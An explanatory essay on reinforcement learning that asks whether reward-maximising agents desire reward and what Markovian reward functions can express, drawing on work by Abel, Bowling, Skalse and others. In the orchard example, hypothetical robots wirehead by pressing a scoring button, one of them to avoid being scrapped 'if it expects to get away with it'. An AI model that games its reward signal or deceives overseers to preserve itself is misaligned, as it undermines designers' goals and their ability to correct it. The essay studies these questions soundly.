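# Do reward-maximising agents desire reward? Markovian reward functions and explicit objectives

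## What is a reward function, and what would it mean to desire reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the program receives a description of its situation and chooses an action. It then enters a new situation and receives a number called the reward. No one shows the program the right action, but over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Programs trained this way have reached expert play in backgammon and Go, and developers now use the method as a stage in training large language models.

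Textbooks and papers commonly describe a program trained with a reward function as an agent whose goal is to maximise reward. Taken literally, this credits the program with a rather odd desire, for the reward number itself rather than for the won game or finished task that the number was meant to track. Whether any program has such a desire depends partly on how the training works and partly on what people mean by "agent", "goal" and "desire".

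### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of the learner's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. This mostly constrains how one describes the world. If an apple tree holds ten apples and then runs out, "standing at the tree" is not detailed enough to count as a state, because what happens next also depends on how many apples have already been picked. Including the number of apples left in the state removes that dependence on history.

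A Markovian reward function assigns a number to the current state and action (or to the transition from one state to the next), regardless of what happened earlier. This rule is distinct from the reward signal, which is the number the agent actually receives at a given step.

Suppose the designer of an orchard robot wants apples, and so builds a scorer that is meant to give a reward of 1 for each apple collected and 0 otherwise. But pressing a button at the edge of the orchard makes the scorer read 5 with no apple collected. The rule in force therefore rewards pressing the button as well as collecting apples, though the designer intended to reward only apples. Mathematically, pressing the button is one more action with a reward, as Markovian as picking an apple. The reward for pressing it is an error only by comparison with what the designer wanted. The intended and actual rules agree almost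 everywhere, but that doesn't help much. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a reward can lead to very bad outcomes even if it only rarely departs from its designers' true utility.

What a reinforcement learner is supposed to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

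Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot has battery for three more steps. It can stay under the tree and pick an apple at each step, or spend two steps walking to the button and press it on the third. With γ = 0.9 the returns are:

- picking: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71
- pressing: 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 4.05

So pressing the button earns more. But with γ = 0.5, picking apples earns more, 1.75 against 1.25, although neither the orchard nor the scorer has changed. The two options break even at a γ of about 0.64. "Maximises reward" is therefore an incomplete description until someone specifies how much later rewards count.

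A policy is the rule for choosing actions, formally a probability for each action in each state. A value function estimates the return an agent can expect from a state, given the policy it follows from there. A state can have a high value even if reaching it earns no reward. After one step along the path to the button, the robot has earned nothing, but with γ = 0.9 the return still to come has risen from 4.05 to 4.5. The philosopher Julia Haas observes in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, that drinking coffee may be rewarding while grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but that grinding still has a high expected value because it leads to the coffee.

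Many algorithms learn such values by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate by the one that follows it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the state just left, V(s′) is that of the state just reached, r is the reward received on the way, and α is a small step size. In a weather example Haas uses, if Monday's forecast gives Saturday a 90% chance of rain and Tuesday's gives it 60%, the forecaster can lower Monday's figure without waiting for Saturday. A program that acts on values or habits learned in this way is model-free. A model-based program also has a model of its surroundings and chooses by predicting what its actions would lead to, as a chess player looks several moves ahead.

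### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that a single number per step is enough to specify what anyone wants. Taha quotes a version of this claim, the reward hypothesis, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a report of a public discussion between Sutton and Haas: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be well understood as maximising the expected sum of one number that the agent receives over time. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) compare the hypothesis's standing in the field to that of the Church–Turing thesis in the theory of computation, because researchers work within it more often than they test it. The hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain formal conditions.

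Even where the reward hypothesis holds, it concerns how a goal can be represented and leaves open whose goal it is. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study the hypothesis through a thought experiment about a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, call goals "subjective" when they are the desires of the agent that does the maximising, and "objective" when they belong to a designer who sends the agent a learning signal. The goal in the orchard example is plainly objective in this sense, because the designer preferred apples before there was a robot, and the scorer exists to pass that preference on. We would need separate evidence to claim that the robot comes to prefer anything as a result.

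### Who is the agent, and what is its objective?

Part of the difficulty is that "the agent" can refer to several things. It can mean the training algorithm, which reads the scorer and adjusts the robot's controls after each attempt. It can mean the trained policy, such as a neural network that turns camera images into movements. It can also mean the whole system of body, camera, gripper and network, perhaps with the algorithm still running. The reward signal goes to the algorithm. The network need not receive it, and if it doesn't, the designer can end the training and unplug the scorer, and the robot will pick apples just as it did before.

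In *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects to calling a policy an "agent" before establishing that it is one. Turner compares this to a detective who picks a suspect at random and starts calling that person the criminal. A policy may deserve the word if it works by planning towards a goal that it represents internally, but researchers would have to find out whether it does. The usage isn't evidence either way, since researchers were already calling policies agents in 1995, long before anyone trained networks of the present kind. One commenter on the post thought the algorithm deserved the name more, because it learns about its environment, produces a plan (the policy) and sees the plan carried out, whereas a policy trained in one environment can be useless in another. The word may be used loosely because reinforcement learning has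 a standard mathematical model of the environment, the Markov decision process, but, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan complain, no standard model of the agent.

"Objective" is just as ambiguous. It can mean what the designer wants, which is apples; what training optimises, which is the expected return from the scorer as built, including the button; or what the trained policy pursues, if it pursues anything, which is a fact about that network. If the designer trains the robot in a fenced part of the orchard, out of reach of the button, the resulting experience fits a policy that pursues apples, one that pursues high readings, and one that pursues red round objects of any sort, although training has optimised the same quantity in every case.

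### Apples, the signal, and the signal as a means

A desire is ordinarily understood as a state of mind with characteristic effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora, who desires tea, tends to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant and keeps coming back to the idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects, if any, is essential to desire, but they generally distinguish intrinsic desire, wanting a thing for its own sake, from instrumental desire, wanting it for what it brings. Haas quotes the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's examples of wanting one's father to be happy, which is intrinsic, and wanting to smell the cat litter only to find out how urgently it needs cleaning, which is instrumental.

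In the orchard example, this distinction separates three robots that an observer could easily confuse. All three know about the button and what it does.

A robot that wants apples has no reason to press the button. It may know that pressing the button makes the scorer read 5, but it cares no more about that reading than about the reading on any other dial.

A robot that wants the reward signal for its own sake collects apples only as a means to that signal, as Haas's coffee drinker grinds beans only as a means to coffee. Once it finds a quicker way to get a high signal, it will take it. Writers on AI call this wireheading, which means producing the reward signal directly instead of the outcomes it was meant to track.

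The remaining robot wants the signal as a means to something else. Suppose the designer scraps robots with low scores, and this robot wants to keep collecting apples next season. It too will press the button if it expects to get away with it. But if the designer stops consulting the scorer, this robot will lose interest in the signal, while the robot that wants the signal for its own sake will keep pressing the button.

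Haas describes reward as the quantity of intrinsic desirability assigned to a state. On this definition, none of these robots would count as desiring reward. A robot that assigns 1 to collecting an apple desires the apple, and the 1 measures how much. It doesn't desire the 1, just as a coffee drinker doesn't desire the desirability of coffee. Here, desiring reward means wanting the reward signal itself.

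Reward is also distinct from pleasure. Taha reports that Sutton and Haas warned against equating reward with feeling good, since an athlete endures painful training for the sake of a later achievement. Turner prefers the term "reinforcement" because the pleasant associations of "reward" can mislead people into thinking that a policy will seek it out. But a commenter who tried to switch found no neutral term for a reward below zero, because "negative reinforcement" in behaviourist psychology means taking away something unpleasant.

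### What "the agent maximises reward" leaves open

The sentence can be true of training, where the algorithm adjusts the network in whatever direction raises the expected return. It can also be true of behaviour, when no other policy would have earned more in that environment. Neither reading settles what the robot wants. Suppose the fence is back, so that the button is out of reach, and a fourth robot joins the three. It has no goals, only a trained habit of turning towards red things and closing its gripper. With three steps of battery and γ = 0.9, all four maximise reward, because each earns 2.71, the most that anything could earn there.

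Taking the fence down helps only partly, because a robot that walks to the button and presses it may want the signal for its own sake or as a means to something else. If the button happens to be red and round, the robot with no goals may press it too.

Each of the first three robots, unlike the fourth, has an explicit objective: a representation inside the agent of what is to be achieved, which guides its choices and is separable from its knowledge of the world. This definition draws on *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), which identifies two features of goals. First, goals direct behaviour rationally, unlike habits, which may not be rational, and unlike desires that never affect what one does. Second, goals combine with one another and with new information. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury will train, but will lengthen the practice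 runs gradually. If they learn that stretching prevents injuries, they will start to stretch, even though their goals have not changed. Abel and Ho do not offer these features as necessary and sufficient conditions, and we should expect borderline cases.

Separability is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose the robot has stored only a table of values, with 4.05 entered for the path to the button. That figure combines how much a reading of 5 counts with how far away the button is. If the button moves one step further away, the entry becomes wrong even though what is worth having hasn't changed, and the robot can't work out the correction from the table alone. A robot with a map and a separate statement of what to bring about could update the map and plan again. A number alone is not such a statement. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself, and that rewards acquire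 meaning through the preferences over behaviour that they express. If every reward in the orchard is doubled, the returns become 5.42 and 8.10, but the same course of action still has the highest return.

An explicit objective may still be inaccessible because it is spread across millions of connection strengths in a network. It is inspectable if an outsider can locate it, read it and check it against behaviour. A line in a planning program that ranks plans by the number of apples in the basket would qualify, provided the program actually uses that ranking to choose. A code comment describing the robot as loving apples would not be enough, because comments don't affect which plan the program chooses.

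Which of these desires a trained system has, if any, determines what we can predict about it in conditions it never met in training, such as an orchard with the fence down. It also bears on what is good for the system, at least on the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare. On that theory, as Barrett explains in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, a thing is good for someone to the extent that they desire it, so a reading of 5 might benefit one robot but not the other.

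## What can a Markovian reward function express, and what can it not?

The reward hypothesis doesn't specify how much of the past a reward function may take into account. A Markovian reward function can use only what the current state records about the past, so it can't express some goals that can be stated in one short sentence.

### Three ways to specify a task

In their thought experiment about Alice the designer and Bob the learner, Abel and colleagues ask what Alice wants before they ask how she could convey it. They consider three forms that her wishes might take:

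- A set of acceptable policies: Alice sorts every possible policy into good and bad.
- An ordering of policies: Alice ranks some policies above others, for instance as great, good and terrible, and needn't rank them all.
- An ordering of trajectories: Alice ranks particular sequences of states and actions. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

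A reward function expresses Alice's task if the returns from the starting state agree with her sorting or ranking. For example, if she has a set of acceptable policies, each must have a higher return than every unacceptable one. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to have equal returns. The analysis covers deterministic policies in environments with finitely many states, and it takes the discount factor as given. It doesn't address whether Bob would learn the right policy.

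For each of the three forms, Abel and colleagues prove that no Markovian reward function can express some combinations of an environment and a task. Abel and Ho word this result more strongly in an informal 2026 summary, as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. That can't be right for an environment with a single state, where a policy is just a choice of one action, because Alice can express any set of policies by giving a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others.

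### Two rooms and two lamps

The main counterexample in the 2021 paper needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two rooms forever, whichever actions it takes. On each visit it lights either a red lamp or a blue one. Alice wants the two rooms to have different colours but doesn't care which room gets which colour.

The state is just the room the robot is in, so a Markovian reward function consists of four numbers. In room 1, the robot gets x₁ for red and x₂ for blue. In room 2, it gets y₁ for red and y₂ for blue. If it starts in room 1 and always lights red there and blue in room 2, its return is

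x₁ + γy₂ + γ²x₁ + γ³y₂ + … = (x₁ + γy₂)/(1 − γ²)

The other three policies work out in the same way:

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Return | Acceptable to Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | red | (x₁ + γy₁)/(1 − γ²) | no |
| red | blue | (x₁ + γy₂)/(1 − γ²) | yes |
| blue | red | (x₂ + γy₁)/(1 − γ²) | yes |
| blue | blue | (x₂ + γy₂)/(1 − γ²) | no |

Red–blue must have a higher return than red–red. These two returns differ only in the reward for room 2, so y₂ must be greater than y₁. But blue–red must also have a higher return than blue–blue, so y₁ must be greater than y₂. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. Abel and colleagues note that Alice can't solve this by choosing a different discount factor, or even by changing how the robot moves between the rooms.

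A Markovian reward function has to give blue in room 2 the same reward whatever the robot did in room 1. Alice could easily express either colour scheme alone. If she gives 1 for red in room 1 and for blue in room 2, and 0 otherwise, then red–blue is the best policy. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markovian reward function. But Alice can't express that both schemes are fine and the mixtures aren't. Similarly, she can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid of squares, because going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both acceptable but most combinations of the two are not.

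In another, less troubling counterexample from the paper, Alice accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs only in a state Bob never reaches. Both produce identical behaviour, so they earn identical returns. Bowling and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that people prefer one policy to another only if they prefer its outcomes.

### Finding a reward function when one exists

Abel and colleagues give procedures that either find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists, so Alice doesn't have to look for contradictions by hand. For any policy, one can calculate how often it will take each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less because of discounting. The policy's return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the corresponding frequency. Requiring one policy to have a higher return than another therefore gives a linear inequality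 in the unknown rewards, like y₂ > y₁ above. The procedures use linear programming, a standard method for such systems, to look for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no Markovian reward function satisfies them all.

When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the procedure needs to compare them only with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because, under any reward function, one can turn any policy into the best one by changing the action in one state at a time, with an improvement at each step. A path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable best one must therefore pass through one of the policies being compared. This also shows what is wrong with the lamps, since red–blue and blue–red differ in both rooms, and any such path between them runs through a policy that Alice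 rejects.

The procedures' running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but writing out a complete ranking of policies would hardly be practical for Alice. With three actions, there are 81 policies in an environment with four states and 59,049 in one with ten. The procedures also require that any number can be used as a reward. If Alice can use only a fixed list of values, such as 0 and 1, finding a reward function that fits a ranking of policies becomes NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in all cases.

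Abel and colleagues also used their procedure to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share that Alice could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results suggest that the lamp example isn't a rare exception, but they don't measure how often real goals are inexpressible, because designers don't choose their goals at random.

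Alice also has to know which environment Bob will be working in. Some tasks can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, but not by the same reward function in all of them.

### Adding memory to the state

A Markovian reward can work in the lamp example if the state records the last colour the robot lit as well as the room. Alice can then give a reward of 1 whenever the new colour differs from the last one, and 0 otherwise. This rule is Markovian because it depends only on the current state and action. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for the first lamp, red–blue and blue–red each earn 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, while red–red and blue–blue earn nothing.

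The repair shows that the theorem concerns a task together with a choice of state. Abel and colleagues accept this and say they take the state as fixed in advance. A defender of the reward hypothesis can therefore answer any counterexample of this kind by saying that the state left something out. But taken far enough, this answer makes the hypothesis hard to test, because if the state contains the robot's entire history, every rule that depends on that history counts as Markovian.

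Adding memory to the state can also make learning much harder. In an environment with ten states and four actions, there are 40 possible state-action combinations for one step of history and about 102 million for five steps. A learner that treats each combination as a separate state has to learn what to do in each one separately. The state needs only the part of the history that matters to the goal, but someone has to know which part that is. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. If the state records only current requests, a robot that assumes the reward is Markovian will behave worse than it could. Designers who add the missing information usually have full knowledge of the environment and the reward rule, but a learner starting from scratch doesn't. The paper's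 algorithms are designed to learn what to remember.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) shows how little memory is enough for problems with a fixed number of steps. Two histories can share one entry in memory if they end in the same physical state, if the decision maker is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and if they remain equivalent after any further shared step. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, merging histories in this way gives the smallest memory that still allows step-by-step evaluation. By a test of this kind, the lamp robot needs to remember only one colour, because anything it lit before that makes no difference to what it should do next. Reward machines, which are a way of writing down such goals, work on the same principle. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025),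 they keep just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again.

### Which preferences fit a Markovian reward

Bowling and colleagues ask exactly which conditions a goal has to meet for a Markovian reward function to express it, rather than looking for goals that fail. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that lead to different histories with different probabilities. They take these preferences as given, without reference to the environment, which only limits which histories can occur.

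Four of the conditions are the axioms of rational choice under uncertainty that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s.

Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies completeness, but someone who cannot compare justice and mercy violates it, because they neither prefer one nor are indifferent between them.

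Transitivity rules out circles, such as preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to chocolate, and chocolate to an apple.

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better. Goals that limit an average can break this axiom. Suppose Alice wants as many apples as possible, provided her orchard robot breaks no more than one branch a day on average. Plan A brings 10 apples and breaks 2 branches a day, and plan B brings 6 apples and breaks 1. Alice prefers B, because A exceeds the limit. If a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot leaves its shed, plan A averages 5 apples and 1 broken branch, and plan B averages 3 apples and half a branch. Both are now within the limit, so Alice prefers A, even though both plans were mixed in the same proportion with the same third option, staying in the shed.

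Continuity means that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. Suppose Alice prefers two apples to one apple, and one apple to an injured bystander. If she would refuse even the smallest chance of an injury to get the second apple, she violates continuity.

If preferences satisfy these four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees a utility function whose average value ranks all lotteries correctly. Alice can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But in general she would need to remember the whole history to calculate this reward.

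To get a Markovian reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and suppose that the same transition t happens first in both cases. The axiom requires this shared beginning to shrink the difference between A and B by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t, or to leave the difference unchanged:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

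Here u is utility and γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. (Bowling and colleagues write the axiom in terms of lotteries, so that it refers only to preferences.) If γ(t) is 1, an agent facing a fair coin toss between A and B doesn't mind whether t is put in front of A or B.

Alice's preferences about the lamps break this axiom. Let A be lighting blue next and B be lighting red next. After a red lamp, Alice prefers A, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). After a blue lamp, she prefers B, so u(B) must be greater than u(A). This is the same contradiction as the one between y₁ and y₂, but here it follows directly from her preferences.

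The resulting theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markovian reward r and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h, and average utility ranks all lotteries as the preferences do. Bowling and colleagues have since formalised the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof.

The discount in this theorem can vary from one transition to another, so the theorem covers more preferences than the usual set-up with a single fixed γ. If one of the robot's actions takes an hour and another takes a day, and Alice discounts by 1% per hour, she needs a γ of 0.99 for the short action and about 0.79 for the long one. Setting γ(t) to 0 means that nothing after t counts, so a designer can use this to mark the end of a game. Setting it to 1 everywhere gives undiscounted totals and also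 covers goals about long-run average reward.

So the reward hypothesis is true of some goals and false of others, and the dispute is now about whether the goals we care about satisfy the axioms. People's choices often violate them, but Bowling and colleagues reply that how someone pursues a goal is separate from what the goal is. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the goals of living things break the axioms too. They say a reward function can handle several drives at once, because a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, and the state can record which matters more at the moment. But an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a limit has the same kind of goal as Alice with her limit on broken branches, and so can violate independence. Their argument against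 completeness is weaker, because it rests on the fact that evolution doesn't rank grass against grasshoppers, and it's unclear that evolution has preferences at all.

### Several objectives, caution and keeping options open

Bowling and colleagues' axioms are general, but it can be hard to tell whether a particular goal satisfies them. Skalse and Abate give more direct tests for three familiar kinds of goal. They use a strict standard, requiring a reward function to rank all policies correctly, including ones that randomise. They do this because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones.

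Suppose Alice scores a driverless taxi separately for safety and punctuality, and wants it to maximise whichever score is lower. One policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. Alice prefers the third. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markovian reward expresses a goal with several scores, then a weighted sum of the scores expresses it too. With positive weights v and w, the first two policies earn 10v and 10w, which average 5(v + w), while the third earns 4(v + w). At least one of the first two therefore earns more than the policy Alice prefers. (Negative weights would reward the taxi for being late or unsafe.) For the same reason, apart from degenerate cases, a Markovian reward cannot express goals such as maximising one score once another has reached a threshold.

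Caution is also hard to express with a Markovian reward. A reward maximiser prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5, because the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the payoffs, which makes the certain option worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But Skalse and Abate prove that, if γ is at least 0.5, no Markovian reward produces returns that are the square root of another reward's returns across all possible trajectories. The only changes that preserve the ranking of trajectories are rescaling the returns and adding a constant. Intuitively, the value of the next apple to a cautious agent depends on how many it already has, which the state may not record. If only one route leads to each state, as in a tree-shaped environment, the state does record this, and a Markovian reward can sometimes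 express caution.

Skalse and Abate call their remaining class of goals "modal", because they concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". The robot needn't go back, but it mustn't cross a stream it can't recross. An ordinary reward function is enough for any one environment, because Alice can use a complete map to find every point of no return and penalise the robot for reaching it. But if someone builds a bridge, her penalties will be in the wrong places, and no single reward function expresses the goal in every environment. Skalse and Abate conclude that ordinary rewards can't capture such goals satisfactorily, since the point of reinforcement learning is to let a program learn in surroundings its designer doesn't fully know. This is a good practical objection, but the result about the lamps is stronger, because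 no Markovian reward can express that goal even in one fully known environment with the original states.

### Absolute priorities

A designer might want safety to come before everything else, so that no number of apples justifies any added risk of injury. A single reward number can't represent this preference. Suppose Alice assigns a reward of 1 to one apple, 2 to two apples and −1,000,000 to an injury. A robot that maximises average reward will still risk an injury for the second apple if the chance of injury is below about one in a million. A larger penalty lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it.

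In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop continuity and keep the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Building on a 1954 theorem by Hausner, they show that preferences of this kind correspond to a list of numbers that the agent compares lexicographically, meaning in order, as words are alphabetised letter by letter. Two numbers are enough if there is one outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs every other consideration, and if past events don't affect preferences about the future. The first number tracks the chance of disaster. The second tracks ordinary reward and matters only when the chances of disaster are equal.

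Much of the usual theory still holds after this change. As long as the discounts are below 1, some policy that never randomises and depends only on the current state is best from every starting point. This is not guaranteed for goals that limit an average, like Alice's limit on broken branches, and the best policy for them may have to randomise. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and limits on averages can violate.

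They also acknowledge that a single number may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. With finitely many policies, there is a smallest difference in risk between any two that aren't equally safe, so a large enough penalty will outweigh any number of apples the riskier one could bring. Skalse and Abate's negative result still applies to lexicographic goals because it covers randomised policies, whose risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Absolute priority also has a drawback, since a robot that puts the slightest reduction in risk before any number of apples may never go out to collect them.

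### From the notation to the agent

The theorems are about what a designer can specify with a Markovian reward. They don't imply that an agent trained with one can't have the goals that such rewards fail to express, or that it has no real goals at all. Alice's wish that the rooms differ is definite, and a programmer could write it into a planner in a single line. Abel and Ho treat Markovian reward as one goal language among many, and list several that can express more, including lexicographic rewards, temporal logic and programs that compute rewards. Skalse and Abate cite learning algorithms for lexicographic, constrained and risk-sensitive goals, and for certain modal ones.

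The theorems also don't limit what a network can learn to represent when it is trained with a Markovian reward. Suppose Alice settles for one colour scheme and rewards red in room 1 and blue in room 2. A network with some memory might learn a separate habit for each room, or it might learn to start with red and then make the rooms differ. Either way, it earns the highest possible return. But if the lamp in room 1 later jams on blue, a network with separate habits will still light room 2 blue and collect the reward there, while one that learned to make the rooms differ will light room 2 red and miss that reward.

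## Does having a reward function amount to having an objective?

As the lamp example showed, a reward function doesn't determine what a network trained on it has learned. We also can't infer a unique reward function from behaviour, because even a complete record of what an agent does fits many of them. Any behaviour maximises at least one reward function, so if "having a reward function" only means behaving in a way that maximises one, everything has one.

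### Rewards as the syntax of a goal

Abel and Ho compare reward functions to sentences. A sentence has a syntax (its form) and a semantics (its meaning). "Rex chased the neighbour's cat" and "the neighbour's cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but describe the same event. On Abel and Ho's account, rewards are the syntax of a goal, and its meaning is a ranking of policies. A single reward of 7 affects that ranking only in combination with the other rewards.

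The same rewards can define different objectives depending on the rule for combining them, which is usually a discounted sum. In the orchard example, lowering the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.5 reversed the ranking of pressing and picking.

Defining a goal by preferences is a choice, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan remark that preferences are just another language for describing goals. How a goal is stated can also matter to whoever has to act on it. In Abel and Ho's example, eating out less and cooking at home more call for much the same behaviour, but the second goal is easier to plan from because it is easier to think of one dish than of all the restaurants to avoid.

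The comparison with language also suggests why a reward function is not automatically anyone's objective. A sentence has a meaning whether or not anyone believes it. Similarly, a reward function ranks policies even if no agent adopts that ranking.

### Different rewards, same ranking

Suppose we replace the orchard's button with a second tree, two steps away, where the robot can pick five apples at once. With three steps of battery and γ = 0.9, staying at the first tree still earns 2.71 and walking to the second earns 4.05.

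Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, such as doubling the rewards in the original orchard, only changes the units, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Adding a constant c to every reward is also harmless if the task never ends. Every return, and so every value, then rises by the same amount:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Suppose the battery lasts forever and the trees regrow instantly. Picking at the first tree forever earns 10, and walking to the second and picking there forever earns 40.5. If the designer subtracts 6 from every reward, both returns fall by 60, to −50 and −19.5. Every reward the robot can receive is now negative, but walking to the second tree is still better by 30.5. (Whether the change could matter to the robot's welfare is a separate question.)

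Adding a constant to every reward can change the best behaviour when episodes vary in length. Suppose the robot again has three steps of battery, there is no second tree, and it can end the episode early by spending one step going into its shed, for a reward of 0. Picking earns 2.71, so it should pick. If the designer subtracts 2 from every reward, picking earns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 and going into the shed earns −2. The robot should now go into the shed immediately, because 2 is subtracted more times in a longer episode.

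The third change, potential-based shaping, rewards progress. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adjusts the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 0 at the first tree, 2 at the halfway point, 3 at the second tree and 0 once the battery is empty. The rewards for walking to the second tree and picking there were 0, 0 and 5. They become:

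- first step: 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8
- second step: 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7
- picking: 5 + 0 − 3 = 2

The return is 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 2 = 4.05, as before. The potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only the starting potential can affect the total, and it affects every policy equally.

The subtraction is essential because it stops the agent from gaining reward by walking back and forth. Turning back at the halfway point earns −2, so walking out and back gains 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. Abel and Ho describe a runner training for a marathon whose intermediate goal is to beat the previous day's time. Unless the runner also minds getting slower, the best policy is to alternate between improving and slipping back forever.

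How narrowly preferences determine a reward function depends on how much we know about them. In the theorem of Bowling and colleagues, the preferences cover histories of every length, and lotteries over those histories. These preferences determine the reward function completely except for its units, so adding a constant or a shaping term would change the preferences it represents. But an observer who only watches an agent act has much less information.

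### Any behaviour maximises something

The changes above preserve the ranking of all policies. An observer who knows only the one policy an agent follows can infer even less about its reward function, because reward functions that rank every other policy differently may still rank this one best. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows how to construct a reward function that a given policy maximises, by assigning 0 to every action the policy takes and −1 to every other action. The policy never incurs a penalty, so no other policy can beat it. If it never randomises, it is the only best policy. This construction works for any policy, including that of a robot that drives into the same fence post all day.

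Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the same objection with simpler systems. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Every system maximises a reward that is always 0. They conclude that we need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise holds that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle.

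Shaping can make any reward function look similar to those the recipe produces, so it is hard to rule out the recipe's reward functions by their form, even if we object that they copy the policy. If the potential of each state is the best return available from there, the shaped reward is 0 for every best action and negative for every other. In the orchard with two trees, if the state includes the remaining battery, each step of the trip to the second tree then earns 0, while picking at the first tree on the first step earns 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 − 4.05 = −1.34. The sizes of the penalties still indicate how much worse the other actions are, but the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal those sizes.

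### Simplicity and prediction

A better reply to the triviality objection is that some attributions predict more than others. If someone moves the tree, "1 per apple" predicts that the robot will go to its new position, whereas the copied reward function still rewards closing the gripper where the tree used to be.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) base a calculation on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that we can predict some things best by physics and others by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. Physics works better for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

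In experiments by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. One group of hypotheses treats it as a device that reacts only to what is directly ahead and to its own last move. The other treats it as an agent that heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The researchers give the two groups equal probability at the start and update on the triangle's path using Bayes' rule. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the device description becomes more than 200 million times as probable as the agent description. When it goes straight to a balloon, the agent description becomes more than 900 times as probable as the device description. The agent description is also more probable when the triangle takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, so a system needn't be efficient to count as an agent.

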